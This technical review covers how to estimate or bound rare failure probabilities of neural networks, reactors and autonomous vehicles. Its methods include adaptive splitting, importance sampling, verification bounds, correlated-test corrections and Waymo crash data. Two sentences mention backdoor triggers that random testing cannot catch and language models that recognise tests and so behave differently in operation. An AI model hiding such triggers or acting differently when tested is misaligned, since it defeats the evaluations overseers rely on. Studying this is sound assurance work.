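Adaptive multilevel splitting does not require anyone to design a q. It requires a score, s(x), that shows how close each case came to failing, such as the peak temperature in a simulated reactor run minus the highest safe temperature. A case fails when its score reaches 0. The method places levels L₁ < L₂ < … below 0 and breaks the rare failure into a chain of more common events:

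p = P(s ≥ L₁) · P(s ≥ L₂ given s ≥ L₁) · … · P(s ≥ 0 given s ≥ L_K₋₁)

where K is the number of levels, counting 0 as the last. The procedure is as follows:

1. Draw N cases from the operating distribution and score them.
2. Set the first level at the score that the top tenth reach, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors at random until there are N cases again.
4. Change each copy by a series of small random moves, rejecting any move that takes its score below the level.
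5. Score the new cases, set the next level in the same way, and repeat until the level reaches 0.
6. Multiply together the shares of cases that reached each level.

Step 4 uses the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which also rejects some moves towards less likely inputs. With enough moves, the copies spread out over the region above the level in the same proportions as inputs occur there in operation.

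Six levels with a conditional probability of 0.1 each correspond to p = 10⁻⁶. With 1,000 samples per level, the relative variance of each factor is 0.9/(1,000 × 0.1), or 0.009. The six variances add up to about 0.054, so the relative error is √0.054, or about 23%. Plain sampling needs about 18 million samples for the same precision.

This is the ideal case, in which the samples at each level are independent. In practice some copies still resemble each other after the moves, which increases the error and can bias the estimate. The 6,000 samples also exclude the moves in step 4, each of which requires another run of the network. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb et al., 2018), which brought splitting to neural networks, uses 10,000 samples per level and 1,000 moves per sample, or about 10 million runs per level. The table shows how many runs these settings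 would require for different failure probabilities, with the relative error from the ideal case.

| Failure probability | Relative error | Runs with splitting | Runs with plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 5% | 30 million | 370,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 7% | 60 million | 185 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 9% | 90 million | 120 billion |
| 10⁻¹² | 10% | 120 million | 93 trillion |

At these settings, splitting is wasteful for a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 and only a modest improvement at 1 in a million. It is more useful at much smaller probabilities, because a failure a thousand times rarer requires only three more levels.

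Webb and colleagues first compared splitting with formal verification on a small network that takes six inputs and predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal tools had already settled 500 properties of this network: 172 had violations and 328 had none. Splitting found violations of all 172 and gave an estimate of zero for the other 328. Plain sampling, with 10 billion samples per property, missed the violations of eight of the 172. It also took about three minutes per property, compared with about three seconds for splitting.

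They then tested how often small random alterations to an image changed the label a network gave it. The largest network had about 2 million parameters. The estimates agreed with plain sampling wherever failures were common enough to compare the two. In another experiment, they followed a digit classifier through training designed to make it resist alterations. Its failure probability fell for medium-sized alterations, but for larger ones it started to rise again after about 20 rounds of training. The formal method used in that training ran out of memory at both sizes of alteration.

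When no failure exists, splitting would continue forever, so the procedure needs a cutoff below which it reports zero. In the training experiment the cutoff was e^(−250), or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰⁹. Such a small probability applies to the assumed distribution, independent random noise on every pixel, and may have little to do with real use. A shadow, for example, changes many pixels together and could cause an error far more often. An estimate above zero comes with an actual failure that anyone can check, but an estimate of zero does not prove that none exists.

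Splitting also depends on a score that rises as samples get closer to a failure. The narrow-bump network described earlier outputs exactly 0 everywhere outside the bump. A score based on that output is the same for every sample outside the bump, so there is no top tenth to select and splitting can't guide the search.

### Crashes in simulated traffic

Much of the later work concerns automated vehicles. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) applies importance sampling to the traffic around the vehicle. The other vehicles drive as people do in recorded traffic, except that at critical moments one of them may make a dangerous manoeuvre, with a probability set by a trained network. The weight of a drive is the product of the ratios of natural to altered probabilities. The ratio is 1 wherever the traffic behaves naturally,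 so the product is less likely to become unstable.

For 400-metre drives on a simulated two-lane highway, the crash probability was 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ in natural traffic and 3.21 × 10⁻³ in altered traffic. Estimating the natural crash probability to within 30%, with 90% confidence, took 190 million drives in natural traffic and about 91,000 in altered traffic. With equal weights for all crashes, about 9,400 drives would have been enough, so the unequal weights increased the number needed about tenfold. The advantage shrinks on longer drives. On a three-lane highway, altered traffic reduced the number of drives needed by a factor of 2,300 for 400-metre drives but 940 for 25-kilometre drives.

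Feng and colleagues also put a real car on two test tracks and surrounded it with simulated traffic. They reached the same precision after 156 drives on one track and 117 on the other. Natural traffic would have required over 20 million drives on each. These counts exclude the simulations used to train the traffic. The tests varied only the roads and the surrounding vehicles, so they don't estimate crashes from other causes, such as fog.

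The car ran Autoware, an open-source driving system that two later projects also tested. *TeraSim* (2025) reports 4.16 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile from about 6,000 simulated episodes, around 2,000 times the human rate. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) puts Autoware's crash rate at about 1,000 times the human rate. Part of the difference comes from the human rates they use, which are 1.86 and 3 crashes per million miles respectively. Crashes this frequent are not a hard test of rare-event methods, because at TeraSim's rate, plain sampling would estimate the crash rate to within 10% after about 24,000 simulated miles.

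A harder problem is that nobody knows π accurately for rare behaviour. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) acknowledges that realistic-looking simulated traffic may still produce dangerous events at the wrong rate. The developers therefore give simulated drivers a chance of making human errors and adjust those chances until each type of crash occurs about as often as in real statistics. They assume that doubling the chance of an error doubles the crashes it causes. Importance sampling cannot correct a mistake in this step. If the simulation makes some dangerous manoeuvre ten times too rare, its contribution to the estimate will be ten times too small, however many drives the assessor runs.

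Some searches find failures without estimating how likely they are. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tests two of them on a commercial truck's planning software, adding errors to the truck's measurements of the position of a vehicle cutting in. Plain sampling found no collisions in 2,000 simulations. A search based on reinforcement learning caused collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs, but nearly all were similar. The other search, which trains a generative model on the most dangerous runs so far, caused only nine collisions in 300 runs, but these were more varied and required more plausible measurement errors. In four of the nine, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the collision. Neither collision rate is a failure probability, because the searches chose errors to cause collisions and Warner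 and colleagues did not reweight the results. The errors also came from a deliberately pessimistic model of the sensors.

*From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of testing in the industry, reports that companies already use splitting, but that practitioners find it difficult when scenarios have many variables. Liu and Feng (2024) warn in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that importance sampling has a similar problem in complex traffic, where its variance can become so large that the method is very inefficient.

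### Failures in a place nobody looked

When failures fall into separate regions and the sampling reaches only some of them, the estimate can be too low while its measured variance is small. This is more dangerous than a large measured variance, from which the assessor can at least tell that the estimate is unreliable.

In the reactor example, suppose the network also mislabels 1 normal reading in a million, which raises p to about 2 × 10⁻⁶. The 19,900 tests include 9,950 normal readings, and the network has a 99% chance of labeling all of them correctly. The assessor then reports about 10⁻⁶ with a relative error of 10%, although the true value is twice as large. In the other 1% of cases, a normal reading fails, with a weight of almost 2, and the estimate jumps to about a hundred times its usual value. The method is still unbiased, because the rare, huge overestimates balance the usual underestimates,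 but an assessor who runs it once will probably get an underestimate.

The same tests also give an upper bound on the error rate that does not depend on where the failures are. Because none of the 9,950 normal readings produced a failure, the error rate on normal readings is at most about 0.0003, with 95% confidence. This bound is 300 times the estimate, and a cautious assessor should report both the bound and the estimate.

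Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, prove that the problem can be much worse. In their example, the input follows a standard normal distribution and failures occur in both tails, but the assessor samples only around the edge of the upper one. If failures are inputs above 5 or below −4.5, for example, the true probability is 3.7 × 10⁻⁶. An assessor who draws 10,000 inputs from a normal distribution centred on 5 will almost certainly get an estimate near 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, with a measured relative error of about 2.4%. The estimate is 13 times too low because most of the failures are in the lower tail. Each draw has about a 1 in 10²¹ chance of landing there, so drawing more samples would reduce the measured error without correcting the estimate.

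Arief and colleagues saw the same thing in an experiment with two failure regions. The cross-entropy method, which repeatedly fits q to the most dangerous samples so far, found only one region when q was a single normal distribution. Its estimates were about 50% too low, but its reported relative error was below 5% for most of the settings tested. Splitting gave estimates 30% to 40% too low. In a longer paper, *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) say they know of no proof that splitting is efficient when it relies on random moves, as it does in practice.

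Seeing more failures during sampling does not necessarily improve the estimate. In one of Feng and colleagues' experiments, a different training method made crashes much more frequent but led to an estimate that was too low.

A q with several parts, one for each failure region, can help. The cross-entropy method performed well with a two-part q in the experiment by Arief and colleagues. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) describes a way to adjust such a mixture automatically, with accurate results for probabilities from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁵. But each part has to be near a region that the search has found. Assessors can repeat the search from different starting points and compare the results, though agreement may only mean that every search missed the same region. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*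 (2026) proposes an estimator with a guarantee for a finite number of samples. Guarantees based on Hoeffding's inequality need an upper limit on the weights. In the two-tailed example, a failure in the lower tail has a weight above 10¹⁵, which would make such a guarantee useless.

Random testing of any kind gives little assurance against a trigger that someone has hidden in a network, because that person can make the trigger extremely unlikely to appear by chance and then use it on purpose.

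### Settling for an upper bound

Arief and colleagues avoid missing failure regions by estimating the probability of a larger set guaranteed to contain every failure. To construct this set, they assume that failures are orthogonally monotone, meaning that if an input fails, any input at least as extreme in every coordinate also fails. Suppose the two inputs measure how hard and for how long the car ahead brakes. If a test with values of 3 and 2 is safe, every combination with values no higher than these must also be safe, so one test rules out failures in a whole rectangle of inputs.

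The method trains a neural network to separate safe samples from failures, then makes it stricter until it labels as safe only inputs inside such rectangles. All other inputs count as possible failures. Because this set has an explicit formula, an optimisation program can find the most likely point in each part of it, and importance sampling can cover all of those points. This gives an estimate of an upper bound on p, with the usual sampling error.

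Arief and colleagues tested their method on a simulation of one car following another, in which the lead driver made 15 random changes of speed over 60 seconds. They report that the method needs 1,000 runs, or about 400 seconds, to assess whether the crash probability is below 10⁻⁸, compared with 3.7 months for plain sampling.

The method relies on a strong assumption, and its bound may be far above p. If the first samples are not close to the edge of the failure region, the method rules out little of the safe space and counts the rest as possible failures. In the two-region experiment, a simpler version that used the rectangles without a trained network gave bounds up to a hundred times higher. The optimisation step also assumes normally distributed inputs, although Arief and colleagues describe extensions to some other distributions.

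If failures are not monotone, the upper bound can be too low. The reactor described earlier, which overheats only at medium feed rates, would break the assumption because a safe test at a high feed rate would wrongly imply that medium rates are safe. Arief and colleagues describe even the car-following example as only close to monotone, so the guarantee does not strictly apply to it.

### Bounds from the network's weights

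If the assessor has the network's weights, a program can calculate bounds on p without relying on random tests to find failures. One approach turns the network and the property into a logical formula and counts the inputs that satisfy it. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019) proves that exact counting is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula. Its method therefore estimates the count to within a chosen factor, with a chosen confidence. The running time does not depend on the number of failures, so rare failures take no longer to count than common ones.

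Their tool works only on binarized networks, whose weights are all +1 or −1. The networks in their tests had between 6,280 and 51,410 parameters, and the tool solved 97.1% of 1,056 formulas within 24 hours each. The tool also treats all inputs as equally likely, so the count gives a failure probability only if inputs are uniformly distributed.

The probabilistic-hull method that Li and colleagues published in April 2026 handles ordinary networks and gives bounds with no error risk. It divides the input space into boxes, called hulls, and uses a formal tool to check whether all inputs in a box are safe, all are unsafe, or neither is provable. The inputs follow a normal distribution, so the probability of each box is easy to calculate exactly. If S is the total probability of the safe boxes and U that of the unsafe ones, then

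U ≤ p ≤ 1 − S

and the gap between the two limits is the probability of the undecided boxes. The method repeatedly takes the most likely undecided box, samples inputs from it to see roughly where safe and unsafe outputs meet, and cuts it into smaller boxes along that boundary. A bad sample can lead to inefficient cuts, but it can't make the bounds wrong, because the formal tool checks every box.

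Li and colleagues tested the method on nine of the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, which have five inputs and six layers of 50 units. The gaps ranged from 0.015 to 0.076, and the runs took 47 to 386 seconds. A simpler method that halves boxes along their longest side did not finish any of the nine within two hours. On rocket-landing networks with nine inputs and five layers of 20 units, the gaps ranged from 0.08 to 0.65.

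These bounds are too wide for rare failures. The best result limits p to 1.5%, which is 150 times the reactor's tolerance. That bound is certain, but 195 random tests without a failure would support the same limit with 95% confidence. The runs stopped when no undecided box had a probability above 10⁻⁵, so even the best result left at least 1,500 boxes undecided. Cutting the boxes further would narrow the bounds, but checking boxes already takes most of the running time, and in the worst case the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

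## When samples are dependent or unlike real operation

IEC 61508, an international safety standard, accepts the failure-free formula only if the tests are independent, follow the same distribution as real use, and come with an adequate way to detect failures. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, explain how a nuclear protection system can meet two of these conditions. The system resets after every shutdown, so each test starts from the same state. Every simulated emergency should also end in a shutdown, so a failure is easy to recognise. A network that processes a continuous stream of sensor readings has neither advantage.

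### Runs of similar readings

Suppose the 29,956 reactor readings come in runs of 100 taken close together. Conditions in the reactor hardly change during a run, so a network that mislabels one reading will probably mislabel some of its neighbours. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) applies a correction that the statistician Leslie Kish published in 1965 for surveys. It divides the sample size n by a design effect, D:

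n_eff = n/D, with D = 1 + (g − 1)ρ

Here g is the number of readings in a run and ρ is the correlation between failures in the same run. ρ is 0 if failures are independent and 1 if each run passes or fails as a whole. With g = 100 and ρ = 0.2, D is 20.8. The 29,956 readings are then equivalent to about 1,440 independent ones, and the limit on the failure rate rises from 0.01% to about 0.2%.

This is an approximation, because D describes the variance of the observed failure rate, whereas the assessor needs the chance of seeing no failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calls the substitution a first-order heuristic and prefers a beta-binomial model, in which each run has its own failure rate drawn from a beta distribution. For the reactor, that model gives a limit of about 0.07%. The design effect gives a higher limit because it is close to the worst case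 for this correlation, where most runs have no failures and each of the others has about 21.

A clean sample gives no information about which pattern applies, or about ρ itself, since without failures there is nothing to correlate. Estimating ρ from the network's numerical scores instead can give the wrong value, as *The Exceedance Design Effect* (Noonan, 2026) shows. On 11,873 reading-comprehension questions grouped by paragraph, a model's scores had almost no correlation within paragraphs (−0.003), but whether a score was above the 90th percentile did have some (0.064). The correlation also depends on the threshold. In a collection of documents, the same 1,000 rows were equivalent to about 217 independent rows with the threshold at the median and about 621 with it at the 95th percentile. If the assessor loosens the definition of failure until some failures appear, the resulting estimate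 of ρ may therefore be wrong for the original definition.

Longer runs hardly help. A formula in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) implies that one run is never equivalent to more than 1/ρ independent readings, which is 5 here. A run of 100 readings is equivalent to 4.8 independent ones, and a run of 1,000 is equivalent to 4.98. Restoring the original limit would take at least 6,000 separate runs, so it is better to spread the readings over many days and operating conditions.

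Runs of unequal length reduce the effective sample size further. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* follows Kish in using the average length as a reasonable approximation, but Noonan shows that this understates the variance when ρ is positive. The correct figure is the sum of the squared lengths divided by the sum of the lengths. If half the runs have 10 readings and half have 190, the average is 100 but the correct figure is 181, and the sample is equivalent to only about 810 independent readings.

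An assessor who has no value for ρ can count each run as a single test. About 300 runs without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that no more than 1% of runs contain a failure, so p can't exceed 1% either. This requires only that the runs are independent. Comparing runs from the same week, sensor or batch of raw material can reveal some dependence, but finding none doesn't prove independence, because a cause that affected every run in the sample alike wouldn't show up in the comparison.

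### A small doubt about independence

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, study an assessor who is almost sure that the tests are independent. Their model has two unknown numbers. One is the failure probability, p, and the other, λ, is the chance that a failure follows a failure. The tests are independent if λ = p and positively correlated if λ is larger. The model assumes that p and λ stay the same throughout and that each result depends only on the one before it. The chance of n passes in a row is then

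(1 − p) · (1 − (1 − λ)p/(1 − p))ⁿ⁻¹

If λ = 0.9, failures come in bursts of ten on average, and the reactor claim needs about 300,000 readings instead of 29,956. If λ = 1, the first result repeats forever and the formula reduces to 1 − p, whatever n is. Salako and Zhao point out in a companion paper, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), that software that exceeds a failure limit of 1 in 10,000 could then have up to a 0.9999 probability of passing every test.

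They combine this model with conservative Bayesian inference, which looks for the least favourable starting beliefs that fit what the assessor is willing to state. In their main example, the assessor starts out 70% sure that p is at most 0.00001 and then sees 100,000 tests without a failure. If the tests are certainly independent, the assessor can be 99% sure that p is below 0.000047. If the assessor gives positive correlation a probability of just 0.35%, the reported limit rises to 0.1, about 2,100 times as high. (Their formula seems to give 0.26, which makes the evidence weaker still.)

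The limit rises so sharply because passing tests cannot count against the λ = 1 explanation. Software with p = 0.00001 has a 37% chance of passing 100,000 independent tests, so the 70% belief in good software falls to a weight of about 0.26. The 0.35% belief in correlation keeps almost all of its weight, 0.0035, which is more than 1% of 0.26, so the assessor can no longer be 99% sure. By the same formula, a starting belief of 0.25% would leave the limit at about 0.00008. The conclusion therefore depends on a difference of 0.1 percentage points in a belief that nobody can measure that precisely.

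More passing tests eventually make the problem worse, because they keep reducing the weight given to good but imperfect software. Confidence doesn't collapse this way if the software might have no faults. A failure followed by a long run of passes can also help, since it rules out λ = 1. Otherwise the assessor needs evidence beyond the test results, such as evidence that the equipment resets between tests or that the test generator can produce difficult cases.

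### Testing on a different mixture of cases

Independent tests can still come from the wrong distribution. Let q(x) be the density of cases in testing and π(x) the density in operation. If π(x) is never more than B times q(x), then each failure is at most B times as likely in operation as in testing, so

p in operation ≤ B · p in testing

and the limit on the failure rate grows by at most a factor of B. The ratio π(x)/q(x) is the same as the weight in importance sampling.

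Bishop and Povyakalo calculate this factor for systems that face several classes of demand. In one example, 3,000 failure-free tests across five classes support a limit of 0.001 with 95% confidence. One class accounts for only six of the tests, or 0.2%. If that class makes up 10.2% of real demands, B is 51 and the limit rises to 0.051 by the simple formula, or 0.040 by an exact calculation. Adding 300 tests to that class keeps the limit below about 0.0022 if any one class is 10 percentage points more common than expected. Adding 300 tests to every class keeps it at 0.001.

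Sometimes the assessor knows only the total variation distance between testing and operation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of cases. If this distance is t, then

p in operation ≤ p in testing + t

A distance of 0.01 raises the reactor limit from 0.0001 to 0.0101, about a hundredfold. For instance, 1% of operational readings could come from a new sensor that testing never included, and the network could mislabel all of them. If the assessor knows neither B nor t, a clean test sets no limit on failures in operation. Kaur illustrates this with an example where failures occur only in a region that testing almost never reaches but operation almost always does. Language models that recognise tests create a similar gap between testing and operation, even when the prompts are realistic.

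B is hardest to estimate for rare states because few appear in the records. A state that makes up a tenth of readings appears about 3,000 times in 30,000, enough to estimate its frequency to within about 2%. An abnormal kind assumed to occur once in 500,000 readings probably won't appear at all. If it doesn't, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its frequency is below 1 in 10,000, which is 50 times the assumed value. Estimating the frequency to within 10% would take about 100 occurrences, or 50 million readings.

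With B = 50, the first formula gives a limit of 0.5%. This limit is too pessimistic if only one kind has become more common, because that kind can't cause more failures than it has occurrences. In that case, the distance t is about 0.0001, and the second formula gives a limit of 0.02%. An assessor who knows both B and t can use the lower limit.

A small number of extra tests of rare states can protect against this uncertainty. Bishop and Povyakalo calculate how many each kind of state needs by multiplying the total number of tests by the possible increase in that kind's frequency. For the reactor, 29,956 × 0.0001 is about three extra cases of each abnormal kind, or 150 in total. If none fails, the overall limit stays at about 0.01% even if every kind occurs as often as 1 in 10,000 times. Setting a limit for any single kind still takes far more cases.

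When the classes in existing tests occur in different proportions than in real operation, *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes reweighting the results by how often each class occurs in a model of operation compared with the tests. This corrects an estimate based on observed failures, but reweighting zero failures still gives zero, so a sample with no failures needs one of the limits above.

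The assessor also has to watch for changes after the system enters service. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) describes a method that monitors how often each class occurs and updates the risk estimate. A class with frequency pᵢ and tᵢ failure-free tests adds pᵢ/(2 + tᵢ) to the estimated failure probability. If an abnormal class with six failure-free tests becomes ten times as common, it needs 72 more such tests to keep its contribution the same. Monitoring can quickly detect changes in common classes, but a month without an alarm doesn't show that the frequencies of rare classes are unchanged.

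### Records that leave out the type of failure

Operational records may also lack details that matter. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that either allows an automated vehicle's planned action or intervenes. It can fail by intervening when there is no danger or by allowing a dangerous action. They compare records that give the type of each failure with records that show only that a failure occurred.

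The assessor in their example starts out 90% sure that the failure probability per decision is at most about 10⁻¹⁰, and wants to be 95% sure that it is below some limit. As long as nothing fails, both kinds of record support the same conclusion. The conclusions differ if the monitor fails once after about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions. If the record omits the type, about 10¹⁰ further correct decisions seem to be enough to restore 95% confidence. If the record includes the type, it takes about 10¹³. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles, each making ten decisions a second, would need about 12 days in the first case and 32 years in the second.

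Ignoring the type of failure leads to more confidence, which seems odd because it means using less information. Suppose the failure was a needless intervention. A sceptic who knows this can argue that nearly all of a good monitor's rare failures would be of the other type, so a needless intervention is strong evidence that the monitor is not good. An analysis that uses only the total failure probability cannot account for this argument, so it is less cautious than it appears and not cautious enough.

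The figure of 10¹³ assumes that each type of failure has a probability of at least 10⁻¹⁵. If the assessor can justify a minimum only for the total probability of failure, the sceptic can suppose that a good monitor never makes needless interventions, and no number of correct decisions will restore confidence. When the types are missing from the log, Salako and Muhammad recommend doing the calculation for every possible combination of types and using the lowest confidence. A complete log avoids this problem, but the types in it may be wrong, and their analysis doesn't model labelling errors.

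### Failures that the check misses

Errors in judging the results have a simpler effect. If the check misses a fraction m of failures, each test has a probability of only (1 − m)p of producing a failure that the assessor sees. A clean sample limits this smaller number to ε, so

p ≤ ε/(1 − m)

If an engineer overlooks 30% of the reactor network's mistakes, the limit rises from 0.0001 to 0.00014. *Probability of Failure of Safety-Critical Systems Subject to Partial Tests* (2010) describes partial tests of oxygen sensors that detected an estimated 42% of failures. If the engineer caught only that share of the network's mistakes, the limit would be 0.00024.

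Assessors can estimate m by planting known mistakes among the readings the engineer checks. If the engineer finds all 59 of 59 planted mistakes, the assessors can be 95% confident that m is below 5% for similar mistakes, but real ones may be harder to spot. If the engineer relies on a reference sensor that sticks in the same way as the reactor's own, m could be close to 1 for stuck sensors, and the clean sample would provide almost no evidence about them.

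A second check may catch fewer additional failures than expected. Two engineers who each miss 30% of failures will together miss 9% if their errors are independent, but they may miss 30% if they both rely on the same misleading readings. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) finds the same problem with repeated verdicts from one language model, and uses the design effect to calculate how many independent verdicts they are equivalent to.

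The check can also raise false alarms. If it wrongly reports a failure once in 10,000 readings, even a perfect network has only a 5% chance of passing the failure-free test. Re-examining every reported failure removes false alarms, but it doesn't find failures that the check missed, and engineers who expect the network to be right may dismiss some real failures. To reduce this bias, the assessor can mix the reported failures with randomly selected passes and ask for a second opinion without revealing which are which.

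Some outcomes can't be observed directly. If a vehicle's monitor applies the brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented a crash or been unnecessary. Salako and Muhammad describe how analysts simulate what would have happened without the intervention, but the analysts' conclusion then depends on the simulation.

### Evidence after the network changes

After a network is retrained, the earlier version's failure-free test record doesn't by itself put an upper bound on the new version's failure rate. Salako and Muhammad restrict their results to the period between major software updates or changes in the operating environment.

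Much of the work behind the old record can still be useful. The list of abnormal kinds and the estimates of how often they occur describe the plant, so they remain valid unless the network helps control it. The labels on the 29,956 readings also remain correct, and running the new network on those readings takes little time. They count as a fresh test only if the developers have not used them to produce or choose the new version. The check's miss rate needs to be reexamined, because the new network may make mistakes that are harder to notice.

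The old results can also support a claim about the new network if the assessor measures how the two versions differ. Let η be the chance that the new network is wrong on a reading that the old one got right. Then

p of the new network ≤ p of the old network + η

Engineers can run both versions on 299,572 fresh readings and label only those on which the versions disagree. If the new network is right on all of those, η is below 0.00001 with 95% confidence. Adding this to the old limit of 0.0001 gives a limit of 0.00011 for the new network, with at least 90% confidence that both limits hold. If the versions disagree on 50 readings, labelling them at two minutes each takes less than two hours, compared with about 1,000 hours for a new set of 29,956.

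This comparison is also weak for rare states, because the 299,572 readings include only about 30 abnormal ones. The new network could have become wrong on almost 10% of abnormal readings without the comparison revealing it, so engineers should also run both versions on the chosen abnormal cases.

A smaller software change may leave more of the evidence valid. If engineers add a rule that overrides the network above a certain temperature, and can prove that it has no effect below that temperature, the results for cooler readings still hold and only the hotter ones need new tests. Changes outside the network can matter as much as retraining. A new sensor driver that rounds temperatures differently changes the network's inputs even though its weights stay the same.

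## Supporting failure rates too low to demonstrate by testing

Some requirements are so strict that no practical number of tests could show that a system meets them, even if every test is independent, realistic and correctly judged. Designers of life-critical systems such as flight controls have traditionally aimed for a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ over a mission of one to ten hours.

### Ten thousand copies for 114 years

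Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how much testing such a requirement takes. If failures arrive at a constant rate and the chance of one in a 10-hour mission is 10⁻⁹, the mean time to failure is

10 / −ln(1 − 10⁻⁹) ≈ 10¹⁰ hours

or about 1.14 million years. Running several copies at once shortens the wait. Ten copies would take about 114,000 years on average to produce one failure, and 10,000 copies would take 114 years. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, note that fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

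Waiting for one failure would still not establish the claim. By the rule of three, 95% confidence requires about 3 × 10¹⁰ hours of testing without a failure, which would take 342 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel. The calculation does not depend on what is inside the system, so it applies to a neural network as much as to the hand-written programs of 1993.

### Extrapolating from repairs

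A reliability-growth model is meant to reduce the amount of testing needed by using the history of repairs. Testers run a program until it fails, fix the bug and start again. If the failure rate drops steadily, they can fit a curve to the record of failures to predict the rate after the latest repair.

Butler and Finelli applied such a model to data from six programs. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after one bug was removed to 0.00077 after six were removed. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the data implies that each repair divides the failure probability by about four. A flight system that processes ten inputs a second needs a failure probability of 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input to meet the 10⁻⁹ requirement, and the line reaches that value when extended to 23 repairs.

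Testers can't fix the 23rd bug until it causes a failure, which the line predicts will happen about once in 10¹⁴ inputs. At ten inputs a second, that would take 340,000 years. Across the six programs, the wait for the last bug ranges from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These figures assume that the line holds for eleven powers of ten beyond the data.

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, point out another weakness of growth models. If the latest change made the system much worse, the model will still predict improvement until the next failure. They still find growth models useful for planning. Using 528 occasions when human drivers took over from test vehicles run by Waymo, a driverless-taxi company, they estimated that the median distance to the next takeover was 7,000 to 8,000 miles.

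Redundancy has a similar problem. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, and the system follows the majority. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two will fail together about three times in 10¹² runs. At one run a second, the chance of a system failure is then about 10⁻⁸ per hour, even though testers only had to measure failure rates of one in a million. But if the versions always failed on the same inputs, the chance would be 0.36% per hour, over 300,000 times higher.

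Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found that the versions failed together much more often than independent ones would. Showing that joint failures are rare enough takes as much testing as checking the original claim directly. If joint failures occurred once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would probably not produce any. Networks trained on the same data are especially likely to share mistakes.

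### Slow systems with fast tests

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely in operation but take little time to test. The expected testing time before one failure is

R · K · t / P

where R is the time each test takes, K is the number of inputs per hour in operation, t is the length of the mission in hours and P is the permitted failure probability. The table uses a 10-hour mission, P = 10⁻⁹ and a tenth of a second per test.

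| Inputs in operation | Expected testing time |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 per day | 1.32 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

A failure-free demonstration with 95% confidence takes three times as long. Butler and Finelli doubt that the exception helps much, because engineers can't slow down a flight-control system to make it easier to test, and slower systems usually take longer to process each input. Faster testing doesn't make growth models practical either. If a system receives one input a minute and testers can run it 1,000 times faster than real time, finding the last bug in each of the six programs would still take 19 to 66 years.

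A network tested separately from the machine around it can fall under the exception. Zakrzewski's aircraft network could run about two million times faster on a test computer than in flight, and a known function supplied the correct answers. The reactor network could probably run as fast, but engineers could never label enough readings.

### What 271 million driverless miles can settle

Road vehicles have a less extreme requirement, but it is still hard to test. In 2013, US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, put that rate into the failure-free formula:

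ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred vehicles driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If deaths do occur, estimating the rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 of them, which would take 8.8 billion miles. Zhao and colleagues cite another RAND result, that it would take about 5 billion miles to show that a vehicle 20% safer than human drivers is safer at all. Even then, the vehicle would have only about an even chance of passing the test.

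Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, up from about 50 million by the end of 2024. This total nearly matches RAND's figure but doesn't complete RAND's test, which requires that nobody dies. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately, and a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Waymo says it still has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes.

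The evidence on more common crashes is much stronger. The table compares Waymo's figures for vehicles involved in crashes per million miles with its estimates for human drivers in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

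The first row represents about three Waymo crashes, when human drivers would have had about 58.

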